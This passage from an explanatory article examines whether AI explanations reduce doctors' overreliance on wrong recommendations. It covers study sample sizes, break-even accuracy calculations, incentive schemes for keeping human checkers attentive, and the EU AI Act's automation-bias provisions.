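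Giving each doctor more wrong recommendations reduces the number of doctors needed, but only to a limit. With ten each, a group needs 48 doctors, and it would still need at least 34 however many films each doctor read. Results split by experience will be even less certain. If half of each group is experienced, the test can reliably detect a fall among the experienced doctors only if it is about 21 points or more.

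A smaller hospital could have each doctor read some films with explanations and others with recommendations alone, in random order. This compares doctors with themselves, so about 28 doctors in total would be enough if each saw five wrong recommendations with explanations and five without, and if explanations affected everyone about equally. But seeing explanations first may change how a doctor treats plain recommendations later. Several hospitals could instead run the larger test together.

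### Is the reduction in overreliance worth it?

Suppose the test shows that, with explanations, doctors accept 45% of wrong recommendations instead of 60%, but reject 14% of right ones instead of 10%. Each film has two possible answers, so a doctor who rejects a wrong recommendation always gets the film right. The table shows what happens in 100 cases.

| | AI 70% accurate | AI 90% accurate |
|---|---|---|
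| Gained by rejecting more wrong advice | 30 × 0.15 = 4.5 | 10 × 0.15 = 1.5 |
| Lost by rejecting more right advice | 70 × 0.04 = 2.8 | 90 × 0.04 = 3.6 |
| Change in correct decisions | +1.7 | −2.1 |

If *a* is the AI's accuracy, the gain and loss are equal when

0.15 × (1 − *a*) = 0.04 × *a*

This gives *a* = 0.15 ÷ 0.19, or about 79%. Explanations increase the number of correct decisions when accuracy is below that level and reduce it when accuracy is above. With more than two possible answers, the break-even point would be lower, because some doctors who reject a wrong diagnosis would choose another wrong one.

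The hospital should use the AI's accuracy at work in this calculation, not its accuracy in the test. In a test where the AI is right on 75% of films, these explanations would add 0.75 correct decisions per 100. If the same AI is right on 95% of films at work, they would lead to about three fewer correct decisions per 100.

The estimated rise in how often doctors reject right advice is also less certain than it looks. To detect a rise from 10% to 14% as reliably as the fall in overreliance, the hospital would need about 260 doctors per group, if each sees 15 right recommendations and the correlation is again 0.2. With 62 per group, the 95% interval around a 4-point rise would run from about −2 to +10 points. If the true rise were 10 points, the break-even accuracy would be 60% instead of 79%. A hospital could therefore find "no significant increase" even if its doctors did reject more right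 advice.

#### When one error is worse than the other

The calculation so far treats all errors as equally harmful. If accepting wrong advice did three times as much harm as rejecting right advice, the break-even accuracy would rise from 79% to 92%.

In medicine, however, the harm usually depends on whether the doctor misses a disease or raises a false alarm, and she can make either mistake by accepting wrong advice or rejecting correct advice. Suppose that missing a collapsed lung is nine times as bad as a false alarm, and that explanations change doctors' behaviour by the same amounts whether the AI's answer is "collapsed lung" or "no collapsed lung".

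- When the AI's answer is "no", accepting it wrongly means a missed collapse, and rejecting it wrongly means a false alarm. Explanations reduce harm as long as fewer than about 97% of the AI's "no" answers are right (1.35 ÷ 1.39).
- When the AI's answer is "yes", accepting it wrongly means a false alarm, and rejecting it wrongly means a missed collapse. Explanations reduce harm only if fewer than about 29% of its "yes" answers are right (0.15 ÷ 0.51).

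The hospital might therefore want explanations with the "no" answers but not with the "yes" answers. It can tell only if it reports the results for each kind of answer separately.

### Why better AI is harder to supervise

If the AI improves after the test, doctors may stop checking it. As the AI's errors become rarer, an organisation has to pay people more to keep looking for them. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon call this the human-AI contracting paradox in research described by the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative.

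For example, suppose checking a film takes effort a doctor values at £1, a check always finds any error, and the hospital pays her for each right answer. If the AI is wrong on one film in ten, checking earns her an extra payment a tenth of the time, so the hospital must pay at least £10 per right answer to make checking worthwhile. If the AI is wrong on one film in 100, the hospital must pay at least £100 per right answer. It would pay this for almost every film, because almost every answer is right even without a check.

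Yin and colleagues prove that this problem affects every payment rule based only on accuracy, although the cost might grow more slowly under some rules. They propose planting errors at a fixed rate and paying a bonus for each one corrected. If 5% of films contain a planted error and each correction earns £20, checking is worth an average of £1 a film however good the AI is, and the bonuses cost the hospital only about £1 a film.

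This test was designed for data labelling, where a planted error harms nobody. A hospital could do something similar by adding old films with settled diagnoses to a doctor's queue, as long as she knows this happens and the software keeps the results out of patients' records. The old films would still take time away from current patients.

Doctors also check the AI's answers because they care about their patients, so they may not need a bonus. The Wharton article warns that professional norms alone won't sustain attention when AI rarely fails, but it bases this on economic reasoning rather than data on doctors. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) presents a model in which even someone more accurate than the AI may rationally defer to it. For example, a doctor who is right 90% of the time might accept the answers of an AI that is right 85% of the time if the extra five points of accuracy aren't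 worth the effort of reading each film.

Fabrizio Dell'Acqua had 181 recruiters review 44 CVs each. Some had no AI support, and the rest had AI of different quality and were told how good theirs was. *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?*, an article from Harvard Business School's AI Institute, reports that recruiters with a 75%-accurate AI did better than those with an 85%-accurate one. The recruiters with the less accurate AI spent longer on each application and checked more of what the AI told them. Dell'Acqua doesn't recommend using worse AI, but the result is a reason to repeat the hospital's test whenever the software changes.

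The Wharton article suggests making an AI's weaknesses predictable, so that people know where to look. If an AI makes errors on five of 100 films, all among the 20 it marks as difficult, checking a marked film is five times as likely to find an error as checking a random one. An explanation that helped doctors recognise those 20 films would make checking more worthwhile even if it never showed them the right answer.

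### What does EU law require?

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to enable the people overseeing high-risk systems to stay aware of automation bias. The European Commission's current text doesn't limit how many wrong recommendations staff may accept or specifically require a test like the one above.

Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published in July, this rule starts to apply on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists, including some in education and hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices. Systems already in use by then fall under the rules only if their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

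*Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law focuses on developers and doesn't adequately address how design and context cause the bias. Making people aware of the bias may not achieve much on its own, since a 20-hour course on AI didn't fully protect the physicians described earlier from being misled by wrong suggestions.
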